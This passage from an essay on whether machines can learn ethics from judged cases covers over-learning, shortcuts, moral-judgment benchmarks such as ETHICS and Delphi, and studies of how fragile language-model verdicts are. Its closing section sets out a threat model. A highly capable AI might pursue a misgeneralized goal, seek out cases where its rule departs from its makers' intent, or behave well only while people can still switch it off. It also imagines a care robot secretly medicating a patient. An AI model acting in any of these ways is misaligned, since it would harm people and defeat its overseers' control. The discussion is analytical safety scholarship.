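Suppose that one in ten of the promises the machine will encounter involves an emergency, and that one in 50 of those emergencies is a car crash on the way to lunch. The strict rule then has an error of 10 per cent on both training cases and new cases, so there is no gap between the two. The crash rule has no training error, but its error on new cases is 10 × 49/50 = 9.8 per cent, so its gap is 9.8 percentage points. High error on both sets of cases is the usual sign of under-learning and a large gap is the usual sign of over-learning, but the two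 rules are almost equally bad in use.

### Flexibility, number and variety

A program is flexible if it can express many different rules. A program that can only give the same answer to every promise will under-learn however many cases it is trained on, because it can't express a rule that treats emergencies differently. If 100 out of 1,000 promises involve emergencies, it would still get 100 wrong.

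A program that stores a separate verdict for every case has the opposite problem. It has no training error, but it has no basis for judging a new case. Guarini uses this point against the most extreme forms of holism about reasons. If killing had no general tendency to count against an act, and saving lives had none to count in favour, people would have to learn the verdict on each combination of features separately. They could then never judge a new case, but they plainly do.

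Most programs fall between these extremes, and they can over-learn through luck. A rule that is wrong about one promise in ten has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, chance of being right about ten promises picked at random. If a program can choose among M rules that are each this bad, the expected number that fit all n training cases is

M × 0.9ⁿ.

With 1,000 such rules and ten cases, about 349 bad rules will fit perfectly. With 100 cases, the expected number falls to 0.03. A more flexible program with a million such rules would have about 27 bad ones left after 100 cases, but the expected number falls below 0.001 after 200. More flexible programs therefore need more cases, but only about 66 more are needed to offset an increase from 1,000 bad rules to a million.

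This calculation assumes that the training cases are a random sample of those the machine will meet. If the designer adds 990 more ordinary promises to her ten, the strict rule's score rises to 99.9 per cent, but the program learns nothing more about emergencies. A single case involving a drowning child would be more useful, because the crash rule gets it wrong. A flexible program could still patch the crash rule by adding "or a drowning child on the way to return a book". After 20 different emergencies, however, the patched rule would need 20 exceptions and the life rule only one, so a program that favours short rules would choose the life rule.

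A neural network's parameter count is a poor guide to how much it will over-learn. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained large networks on images with randomly assigned labels, and the networks memorised the labels perfectly. Yet networks of the same design did well on new images after training on the correct labels. Something in their design, their training or the images led them to learn rules that also worked on images they hadn't seen.

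### Shortcuts

A held-out test can expose over-learning, but a program can also pass the test for the wrong reason. Suppose the designer collects 1,000 judged promises, 900 ordinary ones from an advice column and 100 emergencies from ambulance crews' reports. Only the crews give times on the 24-hour clock, as in "14:35". She trains the program on 800 cases and holds back 200, with the same proportion of emergencies in each group.

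| Rule | Error on the 800 training cases | Error on the 200 held-out cases | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every promise | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Break a promise only in the 80 emergencies from training | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Break a promise if the description uses the 24-hour clock | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Break a promise when keeping it would cost a life | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is based on the assumptions that one promise in ten still involves an emergency, that no emergency exactly repeats an earlier one, and that half of all descriptions in use give times on the 24-hour clock, whether or not a life is at stake. The clock rule is by far the worst of the four, but the designer cannot distinguish it from the right rule using their data.

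The clock rule is a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the verdicts throughout a collection because of how someone assembled the collection, and that fails elsewhere. The rule's error is the same on the training and held-out cases because both sets contain the same accidental pattern.

The best-known illustration is a story about tanks, which Muehlhauser and Helm quote from a 1992 work by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. The US army photographed a forest without tanks, photographed it again on a later day with tanks, and trained a neural network to tell the pictures apart. The network also did well on pictures outside the training set, but it failed when the researchers took more photographs of the same forest. Somebody eventually noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had apparently learned to detect shadows.

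This probably never happened. The writer Gwern Branwen, who collected versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, traced them back to 1992 and found that their details conflicted. He suspects the story grew out of a speculative question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked about early neural network research at a conference in the 1960s.

Researchers have documented the same kind of error elsewhere, though. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues published a study of neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was much more common in one system's images than in the others, so identifying the system helped predict the diagnosis. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on held-out X-rays from the hospitals that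 had supplied the training images.

Muehlhauser and Helm worry that a machine trained on moral cases could generalize the wrong principle in this way, because coincidental patterns may appear in both the training cases and the cases used to check it. This worry is reasonable, but their conclusion that a machine's goals must be explicit to be safe is a much stronger claim. In the tank story, the researchers discovered the error by taking more photographs, without defining a tank. Muehlhauser and Helm also argue in the same chapter that explicit moral rules would fail in a very powerful machine, so making its goals explicit can't be enough to make it safe.

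### A network for killing and letting die

Guarini's neural networks classify cases of killing and of letting people die, and they are small enough to show these errors in a moral setting. He used them to explore Dancy's suggestion that a neural network might learn right from wrong without moral principles.

Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an early version of Guarini's network, which trained on 22 short cases. Guarini labelled a case in which Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved as permissible, and one in which Jack kills Jill and makes a lot of money as impermissible. The network then judged 38 more cases. Wallach calls it relatively good at this but does not say how many it got wrong.

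Wallach also reports that such a network could become biased for or against men or women if the training cases did not show Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things. If Jack usually killed for money and Jill usually killed to save lives, the network could predict the verdict from the name alone. Guarini usually included a Jack version and a Jill version of each case, which prevents this. Wallach leaves open whether more cases would remove such biases. They would do so only if they broke the link between names and verdicts, since more cases with the same imbalance would reinforce it.

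Guarini (2006) found in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* that a network might manage non-trivial classification, but that reclassifying cases, as some people do after reading about Thomson's violinist, was more problematic.

Guarini trained a later network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. The network reads a case one phrase at a time, starting with who acts and whether that person kills or allows someone to die. The cases draw on six motives and eight consequences. A layer of 24 units represents the case so far, and another 24 units store a copy of that representation while the network reads the next phrase. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. The network learned far better when it had to classify each case as it unfolded than when it had to classify only the complete case, and some versions could not learn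 at all from complete cases alone.

He could not train the network reliably with fewer than 24 units in its middle layer. If each of the 24 copies feeds into every unit of that layer, as is usual in this design, the network has 792 adjustable connections. That is more than 13 for each training case, which gave the network ample capacity to memorise the training cases.

The evidence suggests the network did more than that. In four training cases, one person kills another to gain freedom from an imposed burden, and the verdict is "impermissible". In another four, one person allows another to die for the same reason, as in the violinist example, and the verdict is "permissible". The test set contained 33 cases of each kind, and the network matched the intended verdict in all 66. Those 66 are about a quarter of the test cases, so they do not establish the network's overall error rate.

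Guarini also tested the network on incomplete cases. It classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although he had never directly trained it on that case. When he left the action blank and kept the consequence of freedom from a burden, it output "permissible". He infers that killing counted towards "impermissible", freedom counted towards "permissible", and killing outweighed freedom when they occurred together. A network that had only memorised whole cases would not be expected to respond like this.

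But a network can make no errors on those 66 cases and still have seriously under-learned. In Thomson's example, the violinist needs the woman's kidneys for nine months. Many people who think she may disconnect herself would think otherwise if he needed them for only five minutes. The vocabulary of Guarini's network has only one phrase for freedom from an imposed burden, so the network must treat the two situations alike, and no test case written in that vocabulary could expose the mistake.

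Guarini discusses a similar limit. If Jack rapes Jill and Huey enslaves Dewey, the two descriptions share no stated feature, yet a person who understands autonomy sees that both acts violate it. To give the network this concept, a designer might have to redescribe the old cases and retrain it, or add another program that detects violations of autonomy.

### What the remedies can detect

Designers usually fight over-learning by making a program pay for complexity. For example, it could choose the rule with the lowest value of

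training error + c × number of conditions,

where c is a penalty that the designer sets. In the example of the ten promises, the strict rule has no conditions, the life rule has one ("a life is at stake") and the crash rule has two ("a car crash" and "on the way to lunch"). With c = 0.05, their totals are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, so the program chooses the life rule. With c = 0.2, the totals are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and the program falls back on the strict rule. Too heavy a penalty therefore causes under-learning. The method also depends on the vocabulary, since a program with no feature for danger to life can't choose the life rule at any penalty.

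Simplicity can't settle a moral dispute either. Suppose a man promised his late father never to sell the family farm and now wants to sell it to pay for his daughter's education. If people disagree about whether he may, the penalty on complexity favours whichever side has the shorter rule, but a shorter rule is little evidence that a side is right.

Varied cases can keep a machine from relying on a shortcut. If the designer also collected emergencies from the advice column and ordinary promises from ambulance crews, the clock rule would begin to fail. But each extra case needs a verdict, and people often disagree about unusual cases.

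A held-out test needs enough of the cases that matter. If the designer holds back two of her ten promises at random, the emergency has only a one in five chance of being among them. If it isn't, both held-out cases are ordinary promises, and the strict rule and the crash rule each score two out of two. The test also loses value if she keeps adjusting the program until its held-out score improves, because she is fitting it to those cases too.

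When the right verdict is in dispute, a held-out test can only count departures from the recorded verdicts, which are not the same as errors as defined above. For example, Guarini takes no position on abortion, but someone persuaded by Thomson might think the network wrong about many of the 33 killings it classified as intended.

A contrast set consists of slightly altered cases, where the alteration either changes the right verdict or should leave it the same. In the promise example, the designer could change the injured driver into one who is unhurt and waiting for a tow truck. The woman should now keep her lunch date, and a program that still returns the old verdict has not learned that the injury was the reason to break the promise. If the designer changes "14:35" to "twenty-five to three", the verdict should stay the same, and the clock rule fails. The designer is unlikely to try that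 change, though, unless she already suspects that the format of the times is a problem.

Alterations that should change the verdict are of little use where people disagree about the verdict. If the victim of the car crash is a dog, some people will think the woman should still stop and others will not, so the test measures agreement with whoever wrote it. Alterations that should make no difference are more useful. People who disagree about whether Jack may kill Jill to escape a burden can still agree that swapping the two names should not affect the answer. If a program changes its verdict after the swap, it is wrong in at least one of the two cases, and this can be detected without settling the dispute. The test does not detect a program that gives the same wrong verdict in both cases.

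Another remedy is to limit what the program can use when it learns which duty takes priority. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, imagines a robot that must carry a package across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it must not push off, and people in the water, whom it ought to rescue. Sometimes it can't do both. A robot that learns its moral priorities together with its movements might tie those priorities to a particular setting, for instance by learning to put rescue first only when somebody falls in near the south bank. Dargasz calls this instance-specific overfitting.

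Dargasz's robot instead learns from a judge's corrections which facts give it a duty and which duty takes priority when two conflict. This priority doesn't depend on the position of the bridge, so the robot can't over-learn that detail, and it applies wherever the same morally relevant facts hold. In the promise example, such a program would learn from the crash that saving a life outranks keeping a promise, without tying that priority to cars or lunch.

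This should work against over-learning the setting, if the robot recognises the relevant facts. But the same restriction can cause under-learning. Suppose a lifeguard has promised to watch a crowded pool and sees someone collapse across the road. A program whose only rule is that saving a life outranks keeping a promise would send her away from the pool, although her promise also protects lives.

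A mistaken priority would also carry over to new settings as readily as a correct one. Dargasz suggests that a robot that pushes someone off the bridge to rescue a drowning person is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people would say it has no right to endanger one person to save another. If they are right, the robot will make the same mistake whenever it faces that choice.

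## What tests of trained models show

Contrast sets can reveal when a model changes its verdict even though nothing morally relevant has changed, or keeps its verdict when something relevant has. Researchers have looked for both mistakes, first in models trained directly on judged cases and more recently in large language models.

### The hard test in ETHICS

Hendrycks and colleagues trained several language models of the time on ETHICS and tested each one twice. The ordinary test used held-out cases. For the hard test, they added adversarial filtering, which uses trained models to help find and remove cases whose wording gives away the verdict. The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0 per cent on the ordinary test and 47.9 per cent on the hard one, compared with 24.2 per cent for guessing.

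The drop is clearest in the everyday cases, because a model that guesses gets half of them right. BERT-base scored 86.5 per cent on the ordinary test but 48.7 per cent on the hard one, no better than guessing. The ordinary score alone would have been a misleading measure of how much it had learned about right and wrong. RoBERTa-large fell from 90.4 to 63.4 per cent.

Part of this drop comes from how the test was built. Filtering out cases that models find easy lowers their scores even if the wording contains no clues to the answer, because the remaining cases are harder. GPT-3's results suggest that shortcuts also contributed to the drop. It worked from a few examples in its prompt instead of training on thousands, so it had little opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the dataset. Its score fell by only about seven points, from 73.3 to 66.0 per cent, and it beat RoBERTa-large on the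 hard cases. However, the filter may simply have affected GPT-3 less because it is a different type of model.

On the tests of justice, duty and character, a model gets credit only if it judges every item in a group correctly. For example, if somebody asks a neighbour to walk her dog, "the dog is sick" is a reasonable excuse, but "the neighbours don't walk their dog" is not. A model that accepts both gets no credit for the group. On duty, ALBERT-xxlarge scored 64.1 per cent on the ordinary test and 37.2 per cent on the hard one. If each group has four excuses and errors are independent, it judged about 89 and 78 per cent of individual excuses correctly.

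RoBERTa-large, trained to score events by how pleasant they are, gave lower scores to larger prizes: 15.2 for winning $100,000, 14.9 for $101,000 and 11.5 for $101,101. It also rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident. People rarely need to compare such events, so the model probably learned little about them from its training pairs.

The models were also poor at recognising when people disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 posts on which Reddit users were split. Given one contested and one clear case, RoBERTa-large was less confident about the contested one 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The figures for the other two models they tested were 58 and 56 per cent. A care robot with this weakness could not rely on its own confidence to decide when to call the physician.

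### Delphi and its critics

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on many more judgements. They started with Unicorn, a language model with 11 billion parameters that could already answer commonsense questions, and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank. On Norm Bank cases held out of training, Delphi gave the correct verdict 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3. The first version of the paper, in 2021, reported 92.1 and 52.3 per cent. These gaps somewhat overstate Delphi's advantage, because GPT-3 had not been trained on the Norm Bank and also had to infer what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

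Delphi could respond to small changes that mattered. It called killing a bear wrong, but accepted killing one to save a child. It still called killing a bear to please a child wrong, so it was not simply excusing any act that involved a child. It said mowing the lawn late at night was rude when the neighbours were in town, but okay in the middle of nowhere.

Jiang and colleagues chose those examples, but members of the public also sent the online version more than four million queries of their own. Journalists reported that Delphi rated genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy, and being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. A phrase about happiness could apparently outweigh almost anything else in a query. A model can score above 90 per cent and still fail in these ways, because presumably very few held-out cases concern genocide. In their paper, Jiang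 and colleagues acknowledge pervasive biases and inconsistencies.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues replied within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They audited Delphi and objected to building models that return a moral judgement on any text. A user who asks whether she may do something and reads "it's okay" has received advice, even though Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a description of what people think. Talat and colleagues also doubted that pooling many people's judgements produces an ethics, and they wanted the field to concentrate on existing technology and who is accountable for it.

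In a later version of the Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues discuss several of these objections, including whether producing verdicts reinforces the norms behind them. They also argue that machines need some moral sense of their own, because AI systems already screen job applications and drive cars, and regulation and human supervision cannot keep up with them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the project is pointless, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority, because a machine's need for some moral standard is no evidence that crowd opinion is the right one. In 2025 the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* under a new title, *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement through the Delphi Experiment*, which omits the earlier question of whether machines can learn morality.

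### When nothing relevant has changed

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran the recent test with the most cases, reported in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 posts made in early 2025 on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had one model rewrite each post in 11 ways. Four other models then judged the originals and the rewrites. Each model could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or nobody, or say it needed more information.

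Surface edits removed a sentence, or added or changed a trivial detail such as the weather. Persuasive remarks included "Most people I talked to say I overreacted." Point-of-view changes retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang. In a separate test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the question instead of the story. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system message (where developers put standing instructions), or left the instructions out and let the model reply freely. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed.

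| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (three identical runs disagree) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Surface edit | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Persuasive remark | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| Explanation first | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 | 22.8 |
| Instructions in system message | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 | 22.5 |
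| No instructions | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 | 55 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the surface edits as harmless because, on average, they change verdicts no more than the models' ordinary inconsistency does. But the first row counts a case if any of three runs differs, while the rows for rewritten stories compare one new run with the majority of three. If a model gives its less common verdict 5 per cent of the time, three runs will disagree in about 14 per cent of cases, but one new run will differ from the majority in only about 6 per cent. The first row therefore sets too high a threshold, and GPT-4.1's rate of changed verdicts is well above even that. Irrelevant edits probably change some verdicts, though not many.

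Changes in point of view had a much larger effect, which random variation can't explain. But the rewriting may also have changed something morally relevant. Two people checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. Still, van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that retelling a story can change how prominent someone's intentions seem, and intentions matter morally. The rewritten posts also came with questions suited to their format, so the questions may have caused some of the effect.

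The last three rows are not directly comparable with the others. For those format tests, the researchers chose equal numbers of stories from each of four verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts were that the other person was to blame, which was also the most stable verdict. The format tests therefore included a larger share of cases with less stable verdicts. The last row has a further problem because another model had to classify each free reply as one of the five verdicts. When two people did the same for 100 replies, they agreed on only 66 per cent.

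Even so, some of the change under free replies is real. Across all 1,200 stories, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 per cent of cases when asked for a verdict first, and in 9.2 per cent when given no instructions. Without instructions, they tended to sympathise and offer practical advice.

Most of the instability was in borderline cases. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and she feels judged. Three of the four models first said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. A reader might reasonably take that sentence as a sign of his attitude, so the new verdict isn't clearly a mistake, but it is a large change for so little evidence.

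Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts in the format tests.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tried something that should be easier to ignore. They put a short, unrelated story before each case. The story might describe a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They used 30 such stories, and 30 pictures chosen on the same lines, with three small models of 3 to 4 billion adjustable numbers and the much larger GPT-4.1. (GPT-4.1 and one of the small models did not see the pictures.)

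One set of cases came from MoralChoice, which has 687 dilemmas with a clear answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 without one. Unpleasant stories made the models less likely to choose the act that follows the moral rule. The headline result, a fall of more than 30 percentage points on the clear cases, comes from one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered that model's score. The largest gap between unpleasant and neutral stories for any model was a little over ten points, so much of the fall seems to come from adding a story of any kind.

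The effects were weaker in other tests. On 500 everyday acts from the Norm Bank, unpleasant stories made Qwen3 4B over 20 points more likely to answer "It's wrong." GPT-4.1's answers did not shift significantly on those acts or on 250 Reddit posts, although unpleasant stories did lower its score on the clear MoralChoice cases. The pictures had little effect, and the largest average fall was just over one point.

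Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of the small models worse. Letting them reason first reduced the effect without removing it. Qwen3 4B's reasoning suggests that one cause was that the model was partly predicting a person's behaviour, when the researchers wanted a moral choice. After a story about a dirty roommate, its reasoning included the possibility that the user was in a bad mood and what he was therefore likely to do.

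### When something relevant has changed

Testing whether a model wrongly gives two cases the same verdict requires pairs of cases with different right verdicts. In 2021, Denis Emelin and colleagues published Moral Stories, a dataset of 12,000 short narratives. Each gives a norm, a situation and two possible acts, one that follows the norm and one that breaks it. For one test, the researchers set aside a contrast set of stories whose two acts differed least in wording. A model that judges acts by their general vocabulary should do badly on these stories. The models they trained judged acts more accurately when the input also stated the norm, so the models had evidently not learned everything they needed from the other stories.

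Recent work has varied the circumstances of an act while keeping the act the same. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, which stated the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the agent, so that the hostages became "your family".

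Each model answered every version 60 times, with three forms of the question and both orders of the options. Averaging these answers removes most of the effect of format. Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, most by 5 to 15 percentage points.

These models therefore respond to circumstances, but an average shift of that size leaves many verdicts unchanged. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. For example, a model that chooses to kill the gang leader in 20 per cent of its answers, and in 30 per cent when the hostages are its family, still refuses most of the time.

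The experiment can't settle whether the model ought to refuse. Many people think a father may do more for his own child than for a stranger, but a strict utilitarian would say that the hostages' relation to him doesn't change the value of their lives. It is even more doubtful that the vivid descriptions should affect the verdict, because anyone who reads that a gang has kidnapped people can already infer that they are terrified. If only the amount of suffering matters, a model that changes its verdict after reading about screams is making the same mistake as a person whose moral judgment is swayed by a foul smell.

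Sauter and Schirmer compared the models' responses with people's instead of with a right answer. They surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, and each person saw only one version of a dilemma. People moved 12.2 points towards breaking the rule when doing so would help someone close to them, 10.5 points after a vivid description, and 8.3 points when the text spelled out the benefit. For most models, spelling out the benefit had the largest effect.

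Models that matched people's preferences on the original dilemmas did not necessarily match them on what should change the answer. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched people's overall preference in only 35 per cent of the original dilemmas, yet the shifts in its answers after vivid descriptions correlated with people's shifts at about 0.6. GPT-4o mini matched people in 65 per cent of the dilemmas, and its correlation was about 0.5. These correlations are very rough because there were only 20 dilemmas. A measured value of 0.5 is compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the ranking of individual models means little. It is safer to conclude that a test on unaltered cases can miss how a model responds to changes.

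### Listing what matters

Kilov and colleagues tested whether models identify the morally relevant features of a case, regardless of the verdict they reach. Their test, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short cases about issues such as harm, fairness and loyalty, in settings from family life to treatment of outsiders. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed these features for each case. They repeated the task after the researchers added irrelevant details, an unrelated chat or one of the stories from the distractor study.

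The team compared lists using a program that turns text into a row of numbers, with similar rows for texts with similar meanings. Identical rows score 1. The lists from the original and altered cases scored 0.80 to 0.86 on average. Lists from unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. Irrelevant material often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same. Lists from a ninth, far smaller model often scored no higher than lists from unrelated cases, so the measure can detect a failure.

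The result is encouraging, but the standard is low. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model that always gave the same vague list would score perfectly. A score higher than the one for unrelated cases shows only that the two lists are about the same case. A stricter test would compare the score with the similarity between two lists that a model produces for the same unaltered case. The measure might also miss a reversal, since "the patient had consented" and "the patient had not consented" share nearly all their words.

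Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, defend the models against a different set of poor results. In MoReBench, an earlier test, philosophers wrote a checklist for each of 1,000 dilemmas, and models lost marks for every point they left out. Zhu and Lazar object that a good answer to a dilemma doesn't mention everything. They asked models to write their own checklists for 100 of the dilemmas. The checklists from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points, while the same models' ordinary answers covered 68 to 72 per cent.

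They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' lists were too specific by MoReBench's own instructions, and that correcting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. The models' lists included many considerations that the philosophers had missed, more than twice as many as the models had missed from the philosophers' lists.

Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models in the study, covered 86.2 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. This makes it harder to know what a checklist measures, because the task may mostly reward long lists of standard considerations. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations is a different task from organising them into a sound answer.

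A model can evidently list the considerations that matter and still fail to apply them when it has to choose. Llama 3.2 3B's checklists covered 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' points, but its score on clear cases fell by more than 30 points when Shaw and colleagues put an unpleasant story first.

A similar distinction is central to *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, which Julia Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. According to Zhu and Lazar, the paper argues that existing tests show at most moral performance, meaning acceptable outputs, and not moral competence, which would require the model to produce those outputs for suitable reasons. Haas and colleagues also call for tests of how moral judgements respond to the many moral and non-moral factors that can bear on them.

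### Failures to generalize and effects of the question

A model can list the same features of a case each time and still reach different verdicts. Suppose it gives the boyfriend's concern for his girlfriend's health a weight of 50 and her freedom to choose her own tea a weight of 49. A rewording that adds two points to the weight of her freedom would reverse the verdict, although the model would list the same two features both times. If the weights were 80 and 20, the same rewording would not change the verdict.

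This explains much of the difference between clear and borderline cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that rewriting a story was most likely to change a model's verdict when the verdict already varied between runs. In a close case, a changed verdict may reflect a small shift in the weight given to each consideration, and it is not necessarily a moral error if both verdicts are defensible. It is still a problem for fairness, because two people with the same quarrel could get different answers depending on how well they tell it.

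The distractor study is better evidence that models failed to generalize, at least for the small models. On the clear MoralChoice cases, the question stayed the same and the right answer was obvious, so adding a story about a foul smell should not have mattered. The hard test in ETHICS also kept the question the same, and the models' falling scores suggest that they had learned cues specific to the collection. In both tests, models failed to extend a correct verdict to another case that deserved it.

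If GPT-4.1 changes its verdict when the same instructions are moved into the system message, it is responding to the format of the question, and the change is little evidence of whether it learned the right moral rule. A hospital could avoid much of this problem by choosing one format, testing the care robot in that format and keeping it. It would have to test again whenever it changed the format or the model.

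The hospital has much less control over point of view. One nurse may write "I offered Mrs Hill her tablet and she said no", while another writes "The patient refused medication." If the robot treats these differently, the hospital can't prevent the error by changing the question it asks. The effect of point of view may matter more in practice than the larger effects of format, although it is unclear how much of it is a mistake.

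These results do not show that the models are less stable than people. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not give people the retold stories, so there is no human figure to compare with one such as 24.3 per cent. People in the kidney studies also changed their answers to contested comparisons when the facts stayed the same, but those were different cases with only two options.

The four models in the main fragility tests were also older, released between September 2024 and April 2025, while Kilov and colleagues tested models from 2026. Newer models might give more stable verdicts, or they might only be better at listing features. Researchers could find out by asking the same new models for both a verdict and a list of features on the same altered cases.

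### What the results say about learning from cases

Today's language models learned from far more than judged cases, so when one fails, it is hard to tell which part of its training is responsible. For example, the models' reluctance to blame the narrator when they had no instructions seems more likely to have come from training them to be supportive assistants than from a badly chosen set of moral cases.

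The models' successes are as hard to trace to a cause as their failures. Llama 3.2 3B could list most of the philosophers' considerations, but that doesn't mean it could have learned them from a case base of the size a hospital could afford. The failures do suggest that a larger case base alone is unlikely to ensure stable verdicts, because these models' verdicts were unstable even after exposure to vast numbers of moral judgements, in whatever form.

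ETHICS and Delphi come closer to testing the method because their makers trained models on judged cases and measured the results. But much of the models' ability came from outside that training. GPT-3 judged 73.3 per cent of the everyday cases in ETHICS correctly after seeing only a few examples. RoBERTa-large, which trained on the thousands of everyday cases set aside for this, scored 17 points higher than GPT-3 on the ordinary test and slightly lower on the hard one. Over-learning the training cases would produce this pattern, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

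A fairer experiment would train one of two copies of a model on a case base, then test both on the same clear cases and on versions with relevant or irrelevant details changed. If the trained copy did better on ordinary held-out cases but not on the altered ones, it would have learned mainly about that collection of cases. If it also did better on the altered cases, the improvement would be due to the case base. Anthropic's "difficult advice" experiments are closer to this design because they compare models after different kinds of training.

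## Situations unlike the stored cases, and whether recorded reasons help

A contrast set changes one or two details of a familiar case, but a machine in use may also meet situations unlike any in its case base. Suppose the hospital's care robot learned from refusals in which the carer could accept the refusal, ask again or tell the physician. The hospital then connects the robot to the pharmacy and the kitchen, so it can order the refused drug as a syrup and stir it into the patient's juice. No stored verdict covers secret medication, because no carer in the case base had that option.

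This is a distribution shift, a difference between the kinds of case a system trained on and those it meets in use. If p is the share of cases that are new in kind, then

error in use = (1 − p) × error on familiar cases + p × error on new kinds of case.

A held-out test estimates the error rate only on familiar cases. If that rate is 2 per cent and one case in 20 is new in kind, the robot's error rate in use could be anywhere from 1.9 to 6.9 per cent. If its new powers mean that half of its cases are new in kind, the range is 1 to 51 per cent.

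### The argument from novelty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of highly capable AI, applied this worry to machine values in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Muehlhauser and Helm rely on it when they reject learning ethics from cases, and Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, turn it into a challenge to machine ethics as a whole. In outline, the argument runs:

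1. People can judge only situations that exist now or that they can imagine from what exists now.
2. A machine far more capable than people would bring about situations unlike these.
3. The judged cases do not settle how a machine trained on them will act in such situations.
4. So good conduct on the judged cases is no assurance of good conduct once the machine is that capable.

Yudkowsky criticised a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested training a simple machine to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building what it learned into a more powerful machine as that machine's values. Yudkowsky replied that a program trained on pictures of smiling people might also count a tiny drawing of a smiley face as a smile, and that a powerful enough machine could then fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

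Smiles and happiness went together in the training pictures partly because nobody could mass-produce smiles without happiness. The powerful machine can, and it has an incentive to do so if drawing smiles takes fewer resources than making people happy. This makes the argument stronger than the general point that a finite set of verdicts fits many rules. An ordinary program with a slightly wrong rule errs only when it happens to meet a case the rule gets wrong, but a machine that acts to satisfy its rule will look for cases where the rule differs from what its makers intended.

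For the second premise, Shulman and colleagues list four assumptions that machine ethicists usually make. The machine cannot redesign itself. People are more powerful than it is, so they can give it an incentive to cooperate. Its makers can test it in conditions much like those it will work in. They also develop it gradually and supervise it closely. All four hold for the care robot. Shulman and colleagues argue that a machine much more intelligent than people might satisfy none of them, and that motives that produced harmless behaviour at one level of ability could then produce catastrophe. For example, a machine that behaves well only because people can switch it off has no reason to continue once they can't.

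The third premise is more plausible for some new situations than for others. People who grew up before the internet had no trouble seeing that stealing passwords is wrong, because they recognised an old wrong in a new setting. Similarly, putting syrup in the juice is new to the robot's case base, but it also deceives a patient. If the robot learned that deceiving patients is wrong, perhaps from cases about hiding a diagnosis, its training is relevant to the juice case. Whether a situation is new therefore depends on which features the machine has learned to use. The premise is most plausible where a new situation raises a consideration that none of the old ones raised, or separates features that had always occurred together.

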